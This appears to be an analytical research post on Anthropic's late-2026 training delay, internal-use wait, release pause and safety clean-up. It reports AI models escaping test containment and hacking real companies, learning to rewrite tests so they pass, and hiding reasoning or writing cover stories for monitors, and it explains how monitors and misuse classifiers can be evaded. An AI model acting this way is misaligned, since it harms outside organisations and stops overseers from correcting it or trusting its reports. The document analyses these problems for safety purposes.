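In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models to do safety research, after another of its models reached the internet without permission. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI says the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

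Amodei describes Anthropic's own incidents as similar but less severe. Claude models got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organizations' systems. Android Authority, which published Gangwar's article, counted three companies that Claude had hacked.

These were partly failures of containment, as Anthropic's admission about its operational security suggests. A model told to attack a simulated company may attack a real one because it misjudged where the exercise ended, and a better barrier around the test would have prevented the harm. But a well-aligned model should stop when it sees signs that a target is real. Containment also gets harder as models get better at hacking, so Anthropic can't rely on it alone.

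Anthropic responded by pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to monitor them, similar to the one for its cybersecurity tests, and designed the training so that the model would have no incentive to evade the classifier. Most of the reinforcement learning then resumed, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier agents. The clean-up that Amodei described in November looks like a continuation of this work.

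### How a flawed task teaches a model to cheat

A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a grader. For example, a model might get a folder with a broken program and 20 automatic tests, and earn a full score if all the tests pass. It can repair the program, but it can also rewrite the tests so that they always pass, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the grader only counts passed tests, all three approaches earn the same score.

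A small amount of cheating can spread quickly during training. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating always works, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to its average score. If p is the share of attempts that cheat, the share after one round is p / (p + 0.2(1 − p)). Cheating rises to about 5% after one round, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. Real training algorithms take smaller steps in the same direction. Cheating spreads faster on harder tasks, because honest attempts succeed less often. Developers need hard tasks to improve a strong model, so this problem tends to get worse as models improve.

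If many environments reward the model for interfering with checks, it may also learn more than a trick for one folder and start looking for checks wherever it works.

Engineers can clean an environment by moving the checks where the model can't edit them, adding hidden checks with new inputs, or dropping the task. The number of environments makes this difficult. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Staff could not carefully read everything that much money would buy, so AI models probably have to do much of the reviewing.

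Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A developer could use such measurements to identify the most damaging environments and repair them first. But the method is only days old, and Anthropic's clean-up was already under way when it came out.

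### What the model reads in pretraining

Pretraining data can cause trouble in a different way, because pretraining doesn't reward the model for good or bad behaviour. The model learns to predict text, including text about AI. For example, the web now holds many accounts of the July break-in, and a model trained on them learns how AI agents behaved during it. When post-training later teaches the model to act as an AI agent, the model may draw on those accounts, though it is hard to predict how strongly.

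Text and code from older models also cause trouble. AI models now write much of the world's new code, and some of it contains shortcuts they learned from flawed environments. A new model trained on that code can learn the same shortcuts before any reinforcement learning.

Cleaning the data means filtering out harmful documents. If there are a million of them, a filter that catches 99% leaves 10,000. A stricter filter would catch more but would also remove useful material. Anthropic uses Claude for alignment research, so it presumably wants Claude to understand how AI systems go wrong. A model that had never read about deception might be worse at spotting it.

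Post-training can correct some of what a model learns in pretraining, but *Self-Improving Pretraining for Safety, Factuality and Quality* (2026) argues that even several stages of fine-tuning "cannot guarantee the correction of patterns learned during pretraining". Fine-tuning may still correct them most of the time, so this is a better argument for cleaning the data well than for concluding that a model trained on dirty data can't be fixed.

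### Algorithms that make a model harder to watch

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check it, often with other AI models, for signs of cheating or deception. An algorithm that improves a model's results could make the model's written reasoning less useful for these checks.

Suppose researchers found a way for a model to reason by passing long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing in words. The model might be faster and more accurate, but a monitor would have very little to read. To assess the method, the researchers could start with two small models, identical except for the new method, give both tasks that are easy to cheat on, and count how often a monitor caught the cheating. If it caught 90 of 100 cheats by the ordinary model and only 40 of 100 by the new one, the company would have a good reason to change the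 method or drop it.

Such a test takes much less compute than a full training run, but small models may not be able to do what the developer is worried about. A small model might write honest reasoning only because it can't hide anything, and the same algorithm could have a different effect on a full-size model.

### Which work has to come before pretraining?

There is a strong case for cleaning the data before pretraining starts. Anthropic could begin a run on the data it had already cleaned and filter the rest as it went, but it would have to settle most of the data mixture beforehand, because a serious mistake found later could mean repeating part of the run.

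Anthropic needs to assess only some of the algorithms before pretraining starts. These include any change to the model's internal design or to pretraining itself, because Anthropic can't easily swap the design halfway through. It can assess a new reinforcement learning algorithm during pretraining.

The work of cleaning the reinforcement learning environments can mostly be done during pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a second stage that follows pretraining. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so the company presumably trains Claude this way and will not use the environments on the new model until pretraining ends. If pretraining took three months, the people cleaning the environments would have three months without a delay and about four and a half with a six-week delay.

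The alignment argument for delaying pretraining rests mainly on the data and some of the algorithms. That makes it weaker than the security argument, since a thief can steal the weights as early as the first days of a run.

Cleaning the environments early still has some value. Anthropic keeps training its existing models in them, and what those models write can end up in the next model's data. Some methods also use reinforcement learning during pretraining. *Self-Improving Pretraining for Safety, Factuality and Quality* proposes doing this with a strong finished model judging the text that the new model produces. If Anthropic used a similar method, a flawed judge could teach the new model bad habits from the start. Anthropic may also need the same specialists for both the data and the environments, although it could have transferred more staff instead of delaying.

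Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and chips on post-training them, as part of a natural cycle. The list of measures doesn't settle this, because a company in that position would want clean reinforcement learning environments anyway. Work on the data for the next run would be better evidence of a real delay, if an embedded evaluator could confirm that the data was otherwise ready in November.

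### How much can Anthropic do in six weeks?

In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 12% of one year. That is enough time to run 42 experiments in a row if each takes a day, but only six if each takes a week. For many questions about alignment, researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. More staff and chips let a company run experiments in parallel, but that doesn't help much in these cases.

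AI models can probably speed up some of the work. They are well suited to cleaning environments, because an agent can try to exploit a grader, see immediately whether it succeeded, and keep trying around the clock. Running agents this way for six weeks could close a lot of loopholes.

Other alignment work lacks such a clear score. Much of the difficulty at a frontier company is probably finding failures that nobody knows how to measure yet, and extra agents help less with that.

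People also have to pick out the good research proposals before the company commits chips to them, and an agent might produce a hundred proposals overnight. Assessing new algorithms probably requires more of this judgement than cleaning environments does.

A score can also mislead. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them in its written reasoning. If training penalizes the mentions, the model may then take 32 shortcuts and mention only five. Anyone who counted only the mentions would see a 75% fall and think that alignment had improved a lot, when the model had only learned to mention its shortcuts less often.

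Anthropic runs the same risk if it hurries. The easiest improvement to show by January is a drop in recorded bad behaviour, which a model can produce by hiding what it does. The company seems to know this, since it designed its classifier for the environments to avoid rewarding evasion. To be confident this worked, it would also need tests that don't depend on what the model writes, such as planting opportunities to cheat and then checking what the model did.

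Even a thorough clean-up would leave open whether future models will be aligned. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 make the first part of that assessment look generous. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to what he sees as Amodei's underlying belief that "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptable, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Cleaning data and repairing graders are operational work, so they are most likely to help with the faults that Anthropic has already seen.

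Anthropic will also have to decide whether to start pretraining in January before it knows how well the data cleaning worked. It can compare small models trained on the old and cleaned data, but some faults may appear only in a large model, after pretraining is over and post-training has taught the model to act as an agent.

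## What do the waits before internal use and before release hold back?

Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models, Constantin reports. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and said it might grow longer. As reported, it restricts only what Anthropic's own staff and systems do with a new model and does not affect when customers get it. Separately, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and it limited its own use of one.

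### What the 14-day wait covers

The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", in Amodei's words (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic decides which models those are. A successor to Haiku 5.5, the small and cheap version of Claude, would probably not count, because Anthropic's staff already have stronger models. A series of modest upgrades is a harder case. If Anthropic decided that a 10% improvement was too small to count, five such improvements in a row would produce a model about 61% better without any wait.

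The 14 days start when training ends, but developers save copies of a model throughout post-training. A copy from two weeks before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished version. If researchers could use that copy immediately, the wait would hold back very little. Amodei may well intend the rule to cover such copies, but the published descriptions don't mention them.

During the wait, Anthropic can't use the new model to design experiments for its successor, improve the successor's training code or write training data that would make the successor more capable. Staff may use the model for safety work once the company has judged it safe for internal use. The ban doesn't seem to cover other uses, such as mathematics, that aren't aimed at building a better model. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at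 Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Claude that customers don't have.

Safety research and capability research are often hard to tell apart. Repairing a flawed reinforcement learning environment stops the model from learning to cheat, but it also makes training more effective, because the model now earns its score by solving the task. Someone who asks the new model to check the training software for security holes may get back faster software. Anthropic could require staff to record the purpose of each project, and an embedded evaluator could compare a sample of those records with what the model did. Without such a check, the rule depends on how researchers describe their own work.

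The wait gives people time to examine a model before it can pass any faults on to its successor, and it slows down recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that models can't yet build their successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future". He argued that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Lotz reports that Amodei regards the delay as a small first step towards a speed limit.

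### What a wait costs

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time a company loses by waiting to use a new model. It is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's speed. Suppose the new model makes research s times as fast as the previous model does, and the company has to keep using the previous model for w days. In that time it does w days of work at the old speed, when it could have done sw. Once the company can use the new model, making up the shortfall of w(s − 1) takes w(s − 1)/s days, so the wait delays its research by w(1 − 1/s) days.

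| Speed-up from the new model (s) | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

The time lost is never longer than the wait, however good the new model is, because the old model keeps working in the meantime. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that doesn't mean s is 2. METR compared two periods, during which Anthropic brought out several models, whereas s compares one model with the next.

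The formula holds only if s is the speedup of research as a whole, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. Suppose this waiting takes up 70% of the time, and a new model makes the other 30% ten times as fast. The work then takes 73% of the time it used to, so s is only about 1.4, and a 14-day wait sets research back by just under four days.

It also assumes that the company would otherwise use the new model fully from the first day, which seems unlikely because staff need time to learn what a model is good at. Managers can also rearrange the work, giving the new model safety tasks during the wait and saving the capability tasks that would benefit most from it for afterward.

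More importantly, Anthropic has to test a model before any internal use, and the 14 days run during those tests. If the tests take ten days, the wait adds four, and at s = 2, two days are lost. If the tests take two weeks or longer, no time is lost, so a company that already tests its models this carefully could adopt the rule without changing its schedule.

The wait could also set research back by more than the formula's estimate. If the new model can do things that the old one couldn't do at any speed, research that depends on those abilities has to wait the full 14 days.

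A wait slows development more when generations of models follow each other quickly. Suppose one generation takes 90 days to build and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the next three generations take 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days. A 14-day wait adds seven days to each, so they take 52, 29.5 and 18.25 days. That makes the first 16% longer and the last 62% longer, which supports Amodei's view of the wait as a speed limit.

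The limit eventually stops working. In this example, the generation after those takes only 11.25 days even with the older models, so the company finishes its next model before it may use the current one. Research keeps accelerating, with the new models used two weeks late. A wait that is long enough today would therefore have to grow if research became much faster, and Amodei has left open the option of a longer wait.

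### Why Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law

Amodei proposes that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the wait as applying before a "significantly more powerful" model could help to advance the next one. Such models may be a narrower group than those that advance the frontier. If so, the legal wait, though longer than Anthropic's trial, would apply less often.

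A 90-day wait would have a much larger effect than the trial. In the example above, the older model could finish the whole next generation in 90 days, so each new model could help only with the generation after its immediate successor. Testers would also have time to run and repeat long experiments, and to investigate anything odd before the model worked on a successor's code.

Anthropic's own wait is only between a sixth and a quarter as long. The Straits Times takes this as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic and other AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. That is probably part of the explanation, but a company also has a good reason to choose a shorter wait for itself than the one it wants for everybody. If s is 2, a company that waited 60 to 90 days on its own would lose 30 to 45 days in every generation to rivals that didn't wait, whereas a law would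 make the rivals lose time too.

Still, the 14-day trial won't reveal much about how the longer wait would work. Ordinary testing can easily fill two weeks, so during the trial Anthropic may never have a tested, approved model that its researchers aren't allowed to use. With a 60-day wait, this would happen regularly. Researchers would have weeks to relabel their projects as safety work or lobby for exceptions, and managers would see how much they were giving up. Even a 30-day trial on one model would be a better test of the proposal.

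### Is there a six-week period before release?

Anthropic has not announced a six-week wait between finishing a model and releasing it, although some coverage gives that impression. Johnson and Nolan both confuse the training delay with a pause in releases. Neither describes a rule for finished models that specifies testers and what to test, and Lotz, Constantin and The Straits Times don't list one among Anthropic's measures.

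The six weeks most likely come from the training delay. Starting training late doesn't give testers six more weeks with the finished model, because the model doesn't exist yet during those weeks.

Some testing before release happens under other arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for the US government to check the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Developers would take part voluntarily. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized the framework in August but had not published it, so outsiders couldn't see what the tests involved.

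Britain's AISI also tests models before release. A White House hold had put its access in doubt, but Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October that access would continue (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Anthropic's embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture could also do this testing, and could start earlier because they have access inside the company.

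Six weeks would be a long testing period by past standards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times from developers' and evaluators' own documents. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. It had about one week with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SecureBio had eight days in April 2026 to assess two versions of GPT-5.5.

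This can leave little time for repairs, as it did with GPT-5. METR received its first version of the model on July 10 and had preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to fix it and have it checked again within six days, or postpone the launch. A fixed six-week period would help only if the testers reported early in it. They would also need a version close to the final one, because later post-training can change how a model behaves.

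### Why Anthropic paused general release

Amodei attributed the open-ended release pause to Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted by Johnson). Eadicicco describes the aim more broadly, as making sure safety and security measures keep up with development.

Amodei called the pause recent but gave no starting date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay. The simplest reading is that the pause began after that release. If it began earlier, Anthropic either made an exception for those two models or didn't regard them as new frontier models.

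A misuse classifier estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and because harmful requests are rare, the harmless ones blocked can far outnumber them. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others will stop 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones each day. Biologists and security researchers would probably be wrongly blocked most often, because their ordinary questions look most like dangerous ones.

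Catching 95% of requests also gives less protection against people who keep trying. If each rephrased request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With a classifier that catches 99%, the chance falls to 18%, and with one that catches 99.9%, it falls to 2%. Real attempts are not independent, since 20 versions of the same question may all fail for the same reason. The company may also notice the attempts and close the account. But once somebody finds wording that works, others can copy it.

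A more capable model needs a better classifier because each harmful request the classifier misses can do more damage. A weak model that answers a question about attacking a power company may produce something useless, while a strong one might carry out much of the attack. If the expected damage from a missed request doubles, the developer has to halve the number of misses to keep the total expected damage the same. So a classifier could be good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for a stronger model. While Anthropic holds the model back, it can improve the classifier by having staff attack the model and classifier together, then training the classifier on the attacks that get through.

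The pause doesn't affect the models customers already have, so criminals can go on misusing them. The classifiers guarding those models are presumably the same ones Anthropic now considers too weak for their successors. Anthropic also hasn't published a catch rate that would end the pause, so it could end after a large or small improvement.

Anthropic has held models back for longer than six weeks before. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. So a pause without an end date could be the longest of the delays he described in November.

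Anthropic could also pause general release and still let some people outside the company use the model. In June, it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government order that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, O'Brien reports. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the government had approved. Anthropic could do something similar now, since Amodei wrote only about "general release". A few dozen known customers are also much easier to monitor than millions of unknown users.

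### The limits on internal use

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own use of one frontier model for a while to allow for more testing and better monitoring. He didn't name the model or say how long the limit lasted, but his use of the past tense suggests it had ended by the end of November. Unlike the 14-day wait, the limit applied to use of the model in general and depended on the state of Anthropic's testing and controls instead of a number of days.

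Misuse classifiers help little with internal use, because Anthropic knows who its employees are and few of them are likely to ask for help with a biological weapon. The greater danger is what the model might do by itself with the access it is given for its work. An agent that writes Anthropic's software can read the company's code and start jobs on its computers, whereas a customer's copy normally works behind a barrier. A company can restrict such an agent by giving it to fewer people, keeping it away from important systems, or requiring a person to approve its actions. Amodei didn't specify which of these Anthropic used.

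Limited use reduces the damage a model can do, but it also makes rare faults harder to find. If a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, a small group that gives it 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the whole company then gives it 100,000 tasks a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. Testers can improve their chances by creating situations where the model is more likely to misbehave. Even so, Anthropic should probably expect some faults to appear only after it lifts the limit, so it needs good monitoring as well as limited early use.

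OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the stages similarly. It describes keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal deployment, and protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have them. Both companies now treat internal use as a risk in itself, not only as a final test before release.

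Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article's more than two dozen sources, all familiar with the internal debates, said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

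The article cites more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind and good evidence that the debate is real. The article is weaker evidence about any particular model because the sources are anonymous, it doesn't give the share of employees who hold these views, and it often treats the two companies together, so readers can't tell how much applies to Claude.

If the sources are right, better misuse classifiers alone won't make release safe. A classifier can stop a customer from getting dangerous help, but these employees fear a model that deceives the people in charge of it. Amodei's stated condition for ending the release pause doesn't address that fear, although the alignment work and stronger internal monitoring do.

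Mills also reports a debate about whether companies should keep future frontier models internal permanently. They could then sell access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would keep criminals from using the models, but the models would still have the access that makes a badly aligned model most dangerous. Outside researchers would also find it harder to study them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

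The release pause could temporarily produce the same arrangement. Its reported terms don't stop Anthropic from using the paused models itself. Once a model has passed the company's internal checks and its 14 days are over, Anthropic can use it to help build the next generation while customers wait for the classifiers to improve.

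## How much does a six-week delay slow development?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he reasoned that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over a rival, and about an eighth of a one-year lead over a Chinese developer. But this comparison assumes that starting a run six weeks late sets progress back by six weeks, and the actual setback could be quite different.

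### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team worked at the company between August 12 and October 29, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

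METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump.

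The estimate also depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR settled on roughly double and wrote that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, so the pace on messier work could differ.

Readers can't check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

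The table converts six weeks at the present pace into weeks at the earlier pace.

| METR's estimate of the speed-up | Six weeks now, in weeks of earlier progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 6.6 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 8.4 |
| 1.9 (main measure) | 11.4 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 17.4 |

If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the company would probably lose as much progress as it made in two to three months before its development sped up. The delay therefore means a larger loss of capability than it once would have, but it doesn't necessarily let rivals gain more than six weeks. A rival that had sped up just as much would gain exactly six weeks, while one improving half as fast would need 12 weeks to make the same progress.

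### How far apart are the developers?

The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed leading closed models by seven months at attacking a simulated network. Six weeks is about a fifth of that gap, though the gap may differ for other skills. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Chinese companies have been falling behind since Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If so, a six-week delay matters less in competition with them than it used to.

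Amodei says the leading American companies are closer together. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini models. The claim can't be converted into months, but it fits Amodei's picture of a close race, in which a company that really lost six weeks could lose its position.

### Why the delay may cost less than six weeks

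METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Since the acceleration seems to come from faster research, much of it can continue while the large run is delayed. Postponing a run would have slowed it directly if it had come from ever larger runs.

A model's capability depends on both the computing power behind it and the methods that use that power more efficiently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if computing power is still growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast overall. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

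Research during the delay can make up some of the lost time by making the training run more efficient. Suppose that, at the old rate, a year of research cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Six weeks of research would then make training about 13% more efficient, shortening a 90-day run to 79 days and recovering 11 of the 42 days lost. If methods now improve 2.5 times as fast, the gain is about 37%, the run takes 66 days, and the model is about 18 days late. Recovering the whole delay would take an 88% gain, enough to finish the run in 48 days. That seems too much to expect from six weeks of small experiments, and Amodei expects to make up far less than the full delay.

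Having 10% more chips would also shorten the 66-day run to about 60 days. A company that is still adding chips may well have more in January than in November, though a very large run can't always use every new chip immediately.

The delayed model recovers time partly by using improvements that a later model would have had anyway. Without the delay, Anthropic would have used the winter's discoveries in its next run, and some of them in post-training the current model.

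Anthropic can use the chips freed by the delay to post-train its existing Claude models, and its researchers can keep working with those models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) makes a similar point.

Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay is much lower. In modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In the same modelling, the 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept the wait in place as AI took over more of the research.

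Amodei compared the six-week delay with the gaps between companies, where the date of the next model matters most. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is for how much the delay postpones dangerous AI in general. That date depends on a long series of improvements, many of which don't require this training run. A model that comes out three weeks late could therefore lose Anthropic customers and still barely change when the field reaches a dangerous level. If Lifland is even roughly right, the delay is a "very substantial" commercial sacrifice that gains little time for safety.

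### Why it may cost more

The delay could last longer than six weeks, because Amodei left the January date open. A late model also starts helping with research later, which may delay its successors.

The staff transfers could matter more than either. In Cotra's simplest model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and the pace of research is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If 150 people left capability teams of 2,000 and computing power stayed the same, the pace would fall by about 4%, or two weeks of lost research over a year. If the teams had only 500 people, it would fall by 16%, or about 60 days over a year, which is longer than the pretraining delay. The slowdown would continue for as long as those people stayed away.

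AI may make up for part of this loss. Cotra estimates that it may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and cites informal staff reports of about twelvefold. If the remaining researchers can direct more AI agents, the company may lose less than the formula implies. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. The departing senior leads would be hardest to replace in those parts.

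### Does one company's delay only change who leads?

If rivals don't slow down, the main effect of a delay could be to put a less careful company in front. Decker (2026) argues for this view on economic grounds in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. In Decker's account, careful monitoring and occasional delays are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

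The blogger Scott Alexander takes a similar position in his criticism of "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people at reckless AI companies should stop work immediately and warn the public. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander writes that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, and failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

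In the comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if another company does. If Anthropic has an even chance of building it first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic stops for good.

A short delay looks much better. If it lowers Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 45%, the overall chance falls by only one percentage point, to 69%. The delay is worthwhile if the extra work makes up that point. If the work makes only Anthropic's own AI safer, that AI's 80% chance has to rise to a little over 82%. If rivals copy the precautions, a rise of one point for every company is enough.

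These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about the delay. Someone who thinks Anthropic is no safer than its rivals would see no loss in giving up the lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, questions the assumption that careful companies should build dangerous AI first. He argues that a well-meaning plan to build it early and use the lead to make it safe is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan.

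In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving argues that critics overlook limited pauses. In his version, a company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if no other company pauses. It can define the pause to suit its own teams and adapt the definition later with other companies. This limits how much the company can lose if its rivals keep training.

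Like Irving's plan, Anthropic's delay has a limited length and comes with staff transfers. But under Irving's plan, the restart depends on whether others pause, while Anthropic's depends on its own progress in safety and security. Rivals have less reason to respond to Anthropic's delay, because the company may well start in January whatever they do. Irving acknowledges that his condition would be hard to apply, because a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were really pausing, and companies don't often act on such evidence.

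Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race too, and that a company can still set an example from second place. Amodei largely accepts the second point, writing in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead, though less powerfully. Anthropic would therefore keep some of its influence even if a rival passed it, which weakens the case against a short delay. The delay may not change the order of the companies much anyway, because OpenAI had already lost time to its own pause in September.

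### What evidence would show the true effect?

Anthropic could measure much of the recovered time itself. It could keep the training recipe it would have used in November, train small models with that recipe and the new one, and compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same error. In the example above, a gain of 13% would mean Anthropic had recovered 11 days, and a gain of 37% would mean 24 days. An embedded evaluator could confirm the percentage without revealing the methods behind it, if Anthropic allowed the figure to be released.

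The most relevant evidence for Amodei's claim about the race would be the dates on which Anthropic and its rivals reach the same level on the same tests, including with their internal models. A difference of a few weeks would be hard to detect in such data. METR's estimate of the acceleration already ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and measurement is becoming more difficult (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Models are also near the top score on many of Anthropic's tests, so progress on them would appear to slow even if the delay had no effect.

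Changes in how Anthropic uses its chips would be easier to interpret. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. A figure from before November would have been a useful baseline. If safety's share rose sharply over the winter, the delay probably slowed capability work as a whole. If it stayed the same, Anthropic may mostly have moved capability work from the large run to smaller ones.

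## Did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy require the delay?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) almost certainly did not require the delay, though an older version might have. The RSP is the company's own set of rules for which safeguards and risk reports it must provide, depending on what its models can do. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised the policy eight times since, including five times in 2026.

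### How the promise to pause disappeared

The 2023 policy set out the safeguards Anthropic had to have ready for each level of model capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the underlying commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That commitment remained in the policy through three revisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was still far from the dangerous thresholds or the matching safeguards were ready. Covering storage made sense because a thief can take weights that nobody is using.

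On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was apparently still current in November. It justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standards alone.

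That is an argument against unilateral delays, and nine months later Anthropic made one.

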